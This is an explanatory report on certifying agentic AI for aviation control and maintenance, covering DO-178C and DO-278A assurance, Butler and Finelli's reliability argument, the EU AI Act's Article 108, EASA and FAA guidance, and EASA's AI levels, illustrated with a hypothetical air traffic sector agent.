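# Certifying agentic AI in aviation control and maintenance

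## What aviation certification requires and why agentic AI is hard to certify

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product, system or organisation meets the safety rules that apply to it. "Approval" is broader and also covers operations and procedures. Public authorities handle certification in civil aviation, most notably the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose methods much of the world follows. An agentic AI system, or agent, pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions, often through software tools, without a person specifying each step. Aviation companies and air traffic services are starting to test agents for controlling traffic, assisting crews and planning maintenance. Agents are hard to certify because regulators approve equipment on evidence that ties its behaviour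 to written requirements, and agents are useful largely because people don't have to specify their behaviour in advance.

Aviation regulators issue different approvals for designs, equipment, organisations and people. An aircraft design needs a type certificate, and much of the equipment inside needs its own authorisation. An air traffic control centre's radars, radio links and flight-data computers come under separate rules for ground systems. Airlines, repair companies and air traffic service providers hold organisational certificates based on their procedures, staff and risk management. Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers hold personal licences.

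Agents fit these categories badly. An agent that proposes a diversion to a pilot is aircraft equipment. One that plans an airline's hangar visits is used on the ground, and the regulator oversees it indirectly, through the approval of the airline or repair company and through the licensed engineer who signs for the work. An agent that does a controller's job cannot hold a controller's licence, so the regulator has to treat it as equipment or as part of how an organisation works.

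### From severity to assurance level

The reasoning behind certification is most fully documented for large aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the US rule for aircraft systems, uses the failure condition as its unit of analysis. A failure condition is a state that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The applicant, the company seeking approval, classifies each failure condition by its effect, which determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

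| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries; a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
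| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The last column gives the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the applicant's development evidence must be. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the same scale, from A for failures with catastrophic effects to E for failures with no effect.

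The rule that a catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours originated with Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore limited systems to one such accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is 10⁻⁹. The FAA still uses this figure, but never on its own. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience suggests that the event can happen. Light aircraft and ground systems use different probability scales.

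### Why software gets no failure rate

A pump's maker can count how often its pumps wear out, but software does not wear out. A software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure only when some input triggers it, so software failures look random only because the inputs are random.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to measure such software's reliability by testing. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to 1 − e^(−Ktp) for small p. If the program's probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹, its mean time to failure has to be at least about ten billion hours. A tester running one copy should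 expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement helps very little. In one experimental program, the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Developers also cannot write several versions of the program and multiply their failure probabilities together, because nobody can show that the versions fail independently.

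The same calculation gives shorter test times for slow systems. If inputs arrive once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure drops to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set such cases aside because they are not real-time control, but a maintenance planner is such a system. Suppose that it makes one safety-relevant choice an hour, that a wrong choice would be a major failure condition (borrowing the large-aircraft figure of 10⁻⁵), and that one simulated run takes a minute. The expected wait is then about 70 days of computing, and much less on parallel machines. Statistical testing could therefore work for some agents. It needs test cases that resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions. It also needs a way to judge whether each of about 100,000 answers is right, which may be the harder requirement for an open-ended task.

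Complex aircraft systems cannot be tested exhaustively when nobody can list all the states they may enter, so the FAA accepts *development assurance* instead. This is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would have worse effects. DAL A software has a record of how its developers built and checked it, but no assigned failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours. Similarly, the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors, and gives credit for a human action if the person can recognise the cue and the workload is not excessive.

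### The standards behind the evidence

Applicants usually organise system-level work around two documents from the engineering society SAE, ARP4754B for development and ARP4761A for safety assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, allocate them to systems, and derive safety requirements from what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. ARP4754B then guides the architecture (redundant channels, monitors, backups), the assignment of DALs, validation that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification that the system meets them. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the safety assessment to a small neural network that identifies which lamp is plugged into an aircraft computer. Mistaking the lamp's colour had no safety effect, but mistaking another device for a lamp and driving current through it might start a fire, which the paper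 rates as catastrophic. Engineers therefore cannot assign a DAL to a model in isolation, because the severity of an error depends on what the aircraft does with the output.

DO-178C applies when the system design assigns a function to airborne software. RTCA, a US standards body, publishes it, and ED-12C is the identical European edition. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though developers may use an alternative that gives equivalent safety. Under DO-178C, the developer writes high-level requirements for what the software must do, refines them into low-level requirements close to the code, and derives tests from both. The standard sets 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D, and the developer must hold evidence for every one that applies. The requirements, code and tests must also be traceable to one another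 in both directions. According to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*, the links need to reach only the high-level requirements at Level D, but must extend to the source code at Levels A to C. The developer must remove or justify any code that traces to no requirement, because it may be an unintended function. Coverage analysis then identifies code that the tests never exercised. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, at Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

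RTCA document DO-278A covers ground software for communication, navigation, surveillance and air traffic management. It follows the logic of DO-178C but allows more room for commercial off-the-shelf products, since control centres use a good deal of software that was not written for aviation. It has six assurance levels, with lower numbers requiring more work. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists level 1 against catastrophic conditions. European documents often use the abbreviation SWAL, for software assurance level. A planning tool on an airline's office server normally falls under neither DO-178C nor DO-278A, so its assurance depends on the organisation's own approval.

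### Four kinds of agent and one diversion

"Agentic AI" covers several technologies, which conflict with different parts of DO-178C. For example, an on-board function might pick a diversion airport when the destination closes and draft the request to air traffic control. If a bad recommendation would be a major failure condition, the function would be DAL C, which requires traceability down to the code and tests that execute every statement.

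A *rule-based or optimising agent* follows written rules or searches for the option that scores best on set criteria. One requirement might be that the function shall never propose a runway shorter than the computed landing distance. A few lines of code can implement this, and a tester knows what the right answer looks like. An optimiser is slightly harder to verify because its engineers specify the scoring criteria and limits but leave the individual choices to the search. They need a second way to compute the best answer, and proof that the search finishes in time. DO-178C is adequate for this. Acting without a person evidently does not prevent certification. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a small turboprop, uses conventional software to choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is incapacitated.

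A *reinforcement-learning agent* learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score called the reward. Its developers define the reward, perhaps with penalties for delay and fuel use and a much heavier one for unsafe landings. They don't specify what the agent should do when there is a storm over one airport and the runway at the next is short and wet. The agent's behaviour in that situation is determined by thousands or millions of numerical weights learned in training, so it lacks the written requirement that certification expects for each behaviour. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, describes two resulting problems that apply to any neural network. People cannot read the weights, so engineers cannot directly link requirements to the implementation. Coverage also stops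 being meaningful, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100%. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications that executes the same lines whatever the input, so tracing and covering it completely would not show an applicant where the aircraft will divert.

A model's weights are hard to treat as configuration data under DO-178C. The standard has a category for values that developers load separately from the code, but it expects developers to verify those values against requirements, and nobody can say what any individual weight should be.

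*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, a 2026 paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, attributes the conflict between AI and aviation certification to AI being adaptive and non-deterministic.

A "frozen" model, one that has stopped learning, may well be deterministic on suitable hardware, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. But even if a frozen reinforcement-learning agent chooses the same airport every time for the same inputs, the applicant can still have no written reason to expect that choice. An agent that keeps learning in service creates a further problem, which *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* attributes to requirements-based testing, because such testing assumes that the software won't change afterward.

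An *agent built on a large language model* lacks the same requirements and raises further problems. The model has learned to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, and surrounding software lets it call tools such as a weather service, a fuel calculator, or the datalink to air traffic control.

- Its inputs are open-ended. Airport notices, crew remarks and controllers' messages arrive in free text, so testers cannot divide the inputs into normal and abnormal ranges as they would for an airspeed.
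- Its outputs vary, because the software usually picks each next word with some randomness. Developers can switch that off, but a small change of wording in a notice may still change the answer.
- Its tool use has no fixed order. With ten tools and ten steps there are ten billion possible sequences, before anyone considers what the agent enters into each tool.

EASA also expects the applicant to produce the development records for the assigned level and to hand over any of them on request. But a company that rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer seldom has these records.

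*Teams of agents* divide the work. For example, one reads the weather, another plans the fuel, and a third checks the proposal. Each agent's output is another's input, so engineers cannot state what one agent will receive without knowing how the others behave, and the team can go wrong even when each agent does its own task acceptably. The checking agent may miss another agent's error, because two agents that run on the same language model may misread the same notice in the same way. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Butler and Finelli objected that even programs written separately by different people may not fail independently.

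### What AI does in aviation at the end of 2026

In daily operation, AI mostly forecasts and advises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that AI already supports many airline operations but has yet to move beyond decision support into safety-critical roles. In air traffic management, some prototypes have moved from simulators into live airport and airspace operations. Organisations including Austro Control, the Austrian air traffic service, shared lessons from that move at a November meeting covered by Corry (2026) in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*. The products on show included a flight predictor from Indra and a tool from Leonardo that balances flight demand against airspace capacity. Corry does not say which of these products are in routine use, so their inclusion is weak evidence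 of deployment.

The meeting also covered digital assistants for controllers and a speech-recognition system that catches a pilot's mistake in reading back an instruction, all at the demonstration stage. These tools predict, transcribe or propose, but according to Corry, none of them issues a clearance.

Commercial aircraft contained no AI components as of November 2024, according to Luettig and colleagues. The closest to an exception is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at DAL D, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has agreed on how the company can show compliance. The agreement covers one fixed model that gives one kind of advice, and the network is not an agent because it doesn't take a sequence of actions or call tools.

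Research has gone much further, with reinforcement-learning and language-model agents already separating aircraft in simulated airspace. But research topics are a poor guide to what regulators will soon have to judge. Of the 70 papers on aerospace AI that Luettig and colleagues reviewed, 39% dealt with flight management, 34% with predictive maintenance and 4% with air traffic management, and only three of the applications were critical enough to rate as hazardous. Maintenance therefore offers plenty of experience with learned predictions, but a system that predicts when a part will fail does less than an agent that uses the forecast to rearrange the hangar schedule and order the part.

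## Which rules and standards apply to AI in aviation

At the end of 2026, aviation has no finished set of rules for AI. The ordinary aviation rules apply to every system, including one with a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Regulators have added drafts, discussion papers and statements of principle, which differ a lot in legal weight. A *binding* text creates a legal duty. A *proposed* text is a draft that a regulator has published for comment and may still change. An *exploratory* text describes a regulator's thinking, and nobody has to follow it.

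Exploratory texts can still become legally binding for individual projects. When the existing rules don't fit a novel design, the regulator can write a special condition, which is a binding requirement for that design. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its discussion papers to certification projects this way. The FAA also uses issue papers, which record how the rules apply to a novel feature and what evidence the FAA will accept. In practice, a company with a learned component relies on the existing rules plus whatever it can agree with its regulator.

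The table below covers the AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024), the texts EASA is using to adapt that law to aviation, two FAA documents, and a standard from two industry committees.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Use to an applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing aviation regulations, plus any special condition | Binding | Legal basis for every approval |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on the European Commission | None directly, but it shapes future aviation rules |
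| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed | Draft specifications for AI that assists or cooperates with people |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned | Will connect those specifications to each branch of aviation |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Exploratory | Objectives that EASA can turn into a special condition |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Exploratory, in draft | EASA's thinking on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
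| FAA AI roadmap (2024) and automation framework (2025) | Exploratory | Principles and vocabulary |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard, publication unconfirmed | Development process for one kind of machine learning |

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Under the AI Act, a safety component of a regulated product can count as a high-risk AI system. Makers of such systems normally have to meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. But the Act sorts product laws into two lists, and most of the high-risk rules do not apply to products covered by the second, Section B of Annex I, which includes civil aviation. The exceptions are the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and a block of articles that mostly amend other laws.

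Article 108 of the AI Act amends EU aviation law so that the European Commission must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 into account whenever it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The requirements therefore apply to manufacturers only after EASA and the Commission have written them into aviation rules, and manufacturers then show compliance to their usual aviation authority. The phrase "taken into account" gives the Commission some discretion. The lawmakers explained that the Commission should respect the technical features specific to aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and assessment procedures, so an avionics maker should not need a second certificate under the AI Act.

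The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, but made Article 108 apply from 27 July 2026. The Commission's duty is therefore already in force, but applicants have none until the Commission adopts aviation rules. The regulation sets no deadline for those rules, although it requires the Commission to write equivalent rules for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

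The lawmakers also broadened Article 108, which originally covered airworthiness (including maintenance), air traffic management and drones. They added the same duty to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law, which deal with aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers.

Whether an agent comes under these rules depends on the new definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that can postpone an inspection probably meets this definition. Software used solely for optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so an agent that only assigns aircraft to hangar bays is probably excluded.

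The AI Act might also apply to an AI maintenance planner under its separate high-risk heading for employment, which includes systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or personal traits. If an agent assigns jobs to mechanics on that basis, the Act's own requirements would apply directly from 2 December 2027.

### EASA's first proposal

EASA is handling the aviation side of this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published the task's first product, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The NPA proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), shows that it also contains acceptable means of compliance, which are ways of meeting a rule that the regulator agrees in advance to accept.

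*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2), on EASA's scale of how much authority passes to the AI. It excludes Level 3 systems, which act with little or no human involvement.

EASA describes two further limits in *Navigating the Runway*, published by the training-industry publisher Halldale. The agency will initially cap the criticality of AI systems, so AI could not be used for the functions whose failure would do the most damage, however good the applicant's evidence. EASA would also forbid safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers would train a model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented change, and operators would monitor its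 performance for signs of decline.

A frozen neural network easily satisfies that ban. An agent built on a language model is a less clear case, because it can save notes from one task and consult them in the next. Its behaviour then changes with experience even though its weights stay fixed. An applicant would be wise to ask EASA early whether it regards such a memory as learning.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the proposal's premise. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against any framework that could be read as granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That is hard to reconcile with Level 2, where an AI system takes some decisions and actions automatically under human oversight. The association also wants AI certified "to the same standards as any other system", but neural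 networks can't meet the traceability rules in the existing software standards, which is why EASA is writing new specifications.

Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. Even after EASA adopts the specifications, they will still have to be linked to the existing aviation regulations, which EASA told Halldale a second proposal will do. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including those for continuing airworthiness, air traffic services, controller licensing and ground equipment. Until those amendments are made, the rules for repair companies will not refer to the new specifications. The terms of reference also treat aerodromes as outside Article 108, but the article has covered them since July 2026.

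EASA sets objectives for developers, but there is no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for achieving them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center.

### EASA's concept papers

EASA tries out its objectives in concept papers before it drafts rules. It published the current final version, Issue 02, in March 2024. Issue 02 covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA based the rulemaking task on it. EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stored knowledge and logic) and Level 3. EASA (2026) acknowledges that Level 3 leads to operations in which the human user is remote or not present.

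Issue 03 also appears to cover large language models. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA includes them under strict criticality limits and excludes artificial general intelligence because nobody can currently certify it. An essay is weak evidence on which to base a certification plan, but this account is consistent with the programme of EASA's AI conference in September 2026, which listed language models and reinforcement learning as research topics.

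EASA's 2023 roadmap adopted a broad definition of AI that includes symbolic methods such as expert systems, and even search and optimisation. It did so partly because some applicants were going back from neural networks to knowledge-based techniques in order to meet aviation's safety standards. A conventional optimising agent that a company could get approved today under DO-178C may therefore also have to meet AI-specific requirements, depending on how EASA words the final rules.

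Approvals at the higher levels are unlikely soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a human can override, before 2035. He gave 2050 for Level 3 systems that nobody can override. These dates are second-hand, and long-range forecasts about AI have been unreliable, but they suggest that EASA published Issue 03 well ahead of any product it expects to approve.

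### The FAA's roadmap and automation framework

The FAA has proposed no AI regulation comparable to EASA's. Its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance sets out principles, including working within the existing aviation system and moving in small steps, starting where the risk is low. The FAA also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in operation, since the second kind needs a different sort of assurance. Its research page, *Technical Discipline*, concludes that the safety of systems that keep improving in service "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

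The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers automation in general, with AI as one form of it. The FAA classifies individual tasks and avoids labels such as "autonomous aircraft", because tasks on the same aircraft may be automated to different degrees.

| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
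| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

An agent that helps choose a diversion airport is assistive if it gathers weather and runway data and the crew makes the choice. It is supervised if it makes the choice while the crew watches for mistakes, and alternative if the crew can leave it alone but could also do the job themselves. It is autonomous if it flies on a drone whose remote pilot has no means of choosing an airport. The FAA would then expect it to recognise and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition, because nobody can step in. That would be extremely hard to show for a learned agent.

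The FAA also wants one system integrator to take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and third-party suppliers. If an agent on the aircraft used a language model in a remote data centre, the integrator would presumably be responsible for that model and any updates the supplier made to it.

The framework contains no requirements, and the FAA calls it an initial step. It covers aircraft and the people who fly and operate them, so it offers little to a company with an agent for air traffic control or hangar planning. The FAA acknowledges gaps even for aircraft. For example, traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour, and no current method can determine which pilot skills automation has made unnecessary.

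More recent American texts have not filled these gaps. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) covers research from 2021 to 2024 and still describes uncertainty over how to certify such systems with confidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to harmonise their approval pathways for advanced technologies and speed up the integration of automated flight deck systems. This agreement to cooperate adds no new requirements for applicants.

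### Case by case, or a general framework first

The FAA prefers to settle each case with the company that brings it. It says the technology moves quickly and has many possible uses, so applicants should be free to pursue their own concepts. It wants to use existing regulations where it can and change them only slightly where it must, to avoid unintended consequences for the rest of aviation. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on an industry panel whose moderator had spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA. The moderator contrasted this case-by-case approach with trying to regulate every possibility in advance, and said the FAA wants companies to help teach the regulator. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace added that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technique it uses.

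EASA argues that a general framework will make it easier to bring AI into further branches of aviation later, and lets low-risk applications advance faster while critical ones get closer scrutiny. EASA also had less choice than the FAA, because the AI Act obliges the EU to write the Act's requirements into aviation rules. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested that the value for other countries may lie more in shared terminology, questions and expectations about evidence than in copying its rules.

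The FAA's method has the advantage of testing ideas on real products early. Ford said that Collins and the agency worked directly on the cruise-altitude network for more than a year. But the FAA usually keeps issue papers confidential, so the next company may have to repeat much of the negotiation. Such examples may also be of limited use for more complex systems, because a regulator who studies a network that recommends one number learns little about an agent that calls ten tools in an order it chooses.

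EASA's method gives every company the same text to plan from, but it is slow. The agency published its first concept paper in December 2021 and was still working through comments on its first proposal in September 2026. Until the framework is finished, a European applicant must negotiate a special condition too, so the two regulators differ less in practice than in philosophy.

EASA and the FAA disagree about language. EASA describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration between humans and AI, and it has developed the idea of "human-AI teaming". The FAA tells designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because, it argues, "automation is a tool, not a person" and such words give pilots a false picture of what the system can do. A company that wants approval from both regulators may have to describe the same agent in two ways.

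### Standards from industry

Regulators rely on industry standards for much of the detail, as they do with DO-178C. The planned equivalent for AI is a single document with two numbers, ARP6983 from SAE and ED-324 from EUROCAE, the European body for aviation standards. The two organisations formed a joint committee in 2019, which published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft standard for comment in August 2025. That month the committee told the FAA it aimed to publish in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Whether it met that date is unconfirmed. After publication, EASA and the FAA would still have to recognise the standard before an applicant could treat it as an agreed route.

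The scope matters more for agents than the date does. In its work programme for 2026, EUROCAE (2025) limits the first release to supervised machine learning done off board, which means that developers train a model on examples with the right answers and finish training before the model goes into the aircraft or ground system. This suits a network that recognises runways in camera images, but it excludes reinforcement learning, which offers no right answers to copy, and much of the training used for language models. The committee plans to take up other techniques later, and EUROCAE has a target date of 30 June 2027 for a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning. A standard would come after that report, so one for reinforcement-learning agents is probably years away.

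In the meantime, applicants draw on documents from outside aviation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance but sets no requirements. UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It helps applicants organise a safety argument and check it for omissions. Following either document may improve an applicant's case, but an aviation regulator does not have to accept it.

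### The first approvals of learned components

Brazil's civil aviation agency, rather than EASA or the FAA, seems to have approved a learned component for an aircraft. On 29 December 2025 it announced a special condition on the use of AI in aircraft, including neural networks and machine learning, which it issued when it approved an onboard system for an Embraer aircraft (Anac, 2025). The system's assurance level is unconfirmed, which limits the approval's value as a precedent, because an approval at DAL D would show far less than one at DAL B. Anac presents the special condition as a framework for certifying aircraft systems developed with AI, so later applicants in Brazil may be able to build on it, but elsewhere they would still need the local regulator to agree.

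In the United States, the closest case is the Collins altitude network at DAL D, but the FAA's agreement with the company is not a certificate.

In Europe, the leading candidate for approval has been a camera-based system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft and alerts the pilot. Daedalean applied in December 2021, and by April 2022 both the FAA and EASA had issued project-specific papers on the system. The company planned to reach DAL C in 2023 and, a year later, DAL B for a system that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected approval date for traffic detection. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri in an interview that the company was still aiming for "the end of this year". According to Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System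 Certifications*, EASA might instead first approve a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun. In September 2026 EASA still listed assistance to aircrew among the uses that people are exploring, which suggests, but does not prove, that no such system had been approved.

Daedalean's experience shows that the case-by-case method can be slow. The regulators wrote down their positions within about four months of the application, but years later they still had not certified the product, even though it only advises a pilot.

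There appears to be no public record of a learned component being approved at a stated assurance level for air traffic systems. EASA's September paper puts assistance to air traffic controllers in the same exploratory group.

### Agents with no approval route

A company can always ask a regulator for a special condition. "No route" here means that no rule, formal proposal or recognised standard tells the company what evidence would be enough. Conventional rule-based and optimising agents do have a route, through DO-178C in the air and DO-278A on the ground. The main cases without one are these:

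- **Reinforcement-learning agents.** EASA has only just begun to explore the technique in Issue 03, and the first release of ARP6983/ED-324 excludes it.
- **Agents built on large language models.** Their position is weaker still, because the applicant seldom has the model's development records. A team of agents that includes one has no better route than that agent would have alone.
- **Agents that keep learning in service.** EASA proposes to forbid them in safety-related uses, and the FAA does not think that traditional assurance can cover them.
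- **Learned agents that act without human supervision.** Issue 03 discusses them at Level 3, but NPA 2025-07 leaves them out.

Ground tools can partly avoid the problem. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that an AI tool in an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. An airline could therefore let a language-model agent draft a maintenance plan today if a qualified engineer checks every item against the approved maintenance data. But if the check takes as long as writing the plan by hand, the airline gains little from the agent.

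## Defining the agent's function, authority and operating limits

An applicant first has to define what the agent does, how much it may decide, and the conditions in which it may operate. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask for this before they discuss detailed approval routes. Developers can take this step even if they have no approval route. The objectives for it in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper apply to every kind of learning, although the paper's guidance on training and testing excludes reinforcement learning.

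The applicant writes a concept of operations (ConOps), which describes how people will use the system. The applicant also divides the functions between people and machine, and that division determines the AI level. The applicant declares the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which people may use the whole system, and refines it into an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. Carmakers use "ODD" for what EASA calls the OD, so documents from the two industries are easy to misread.

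### A concept of operations for one air traffic sector

The *sector agent* is a hypothetical agent that issues clearances in one en-route sector. An en-route sector is a block of airspace that aircraft cross between climbing away from one airport and descending towards another. A clearance is permission for a pilot to do something, such as climb or turn onto a new heading. Controllers in such a sector typically keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

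The sector agent has three parts. A neural network uses radar tracks and flight plans to pick the next clearance. Developers train this network in a simulator by reinforcement learning and then freeze it. A language model reads free text, such as pilots' datalink messages and the controller's notes. Conventional software predicts flight paths, checks for conflicts and sends clearances over the datalink.

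In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) proposes five steps, adapted from a general engineering standard, for writing a ConOps. The applicant describes the current system, explains what will change and why, describes the proposed system, allocates the tasks, and writes operational scenarios. For the sector agent, the current system is a team of controllers and supervisors. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers assign paths to the aircraft in their sector and share responsibility for handing them over safely to the next one, while supervisors watch the wider traffic flow and look out for emergencies.

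A scenario is a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event, such as two aircraft converging at the same level. Some scenarios must cover failures, for example a radar feed that stops while an aircraft is turning. EU air traffic rules define a "functional system" as a combination of people, procedures and equipment, so the description should include the controller's procedure for rejecting a clearance as well as the software.

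Dividing the tasks takes care, because a test can leave out work that someone must do in live operations. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists controller competences and marks which ones its agents cover. Resolving conflicts and transferring aircraft to the next sector in good time are in scope, and coordinating with colleagues is partly in scope. Getting the next sector's agreement to accept an aircraft on a heading is out of scope, because the test assumes that agreement. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a live sector someone has to request the agreement and the neighbouring sector may refuse, so the ConOps has to name who makes the request.

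### EASA's AI levels

EASA's AI levels depend on which functions the system performs (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, acting) and on what authority the human and the system each have, meaning what each can decide without the other's approval.

| AI level | What the system does | Question that moves a system up to this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to decisions | (lowest level) |
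| 1A | Organises, combines or predicts information for a person | Does a person interact with it directly? |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a course of action | Does it support a decision? |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while a person can check every decision and override it | Does it carry out actions or decisions itself? |
| 2B | Takes some decisions on its own and shares tasks with a person, who can still intervene in every action | Does it hold some authority, and can it reallocate tasks during the work? |
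| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person oversees it and steps in after an alert | Can the person override it only when safety or security requires? |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Is there no person who could intervene? |

Issue 02 starts at Level 1A. EASA's newer texts include a Level 0, which, according to mefby, differs from Level 1 only in whether the system has direct contact with a user.

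Under EASA's rules, an applicant who is unsure of a system's level should assume the higher one, and a system with several capabilities takes the level of its highest-level capability. The level is also static, so if the sector agent can send clearances by itself only at night, that capability sets its level during the day too.

The table below gives three versions of the sector agent.

| Task | Suggests | Acts under supervision | Acts alone |
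| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find conflicts | Agent and controller | Agent and controller | Agent |
| Choose the clearance | Controller, from the agent's options | Agent | Agent |
| Send the clearance | Controller | Agent, unless the controller stops it | Agent |
| Agree unusual handovers | Controller | Controller | Remote supervisor |
| Handle emergencies | Controller | Controller | Remote supervisor, after an alert |
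| **AI level** | **1B** | **2B** | **3A** |

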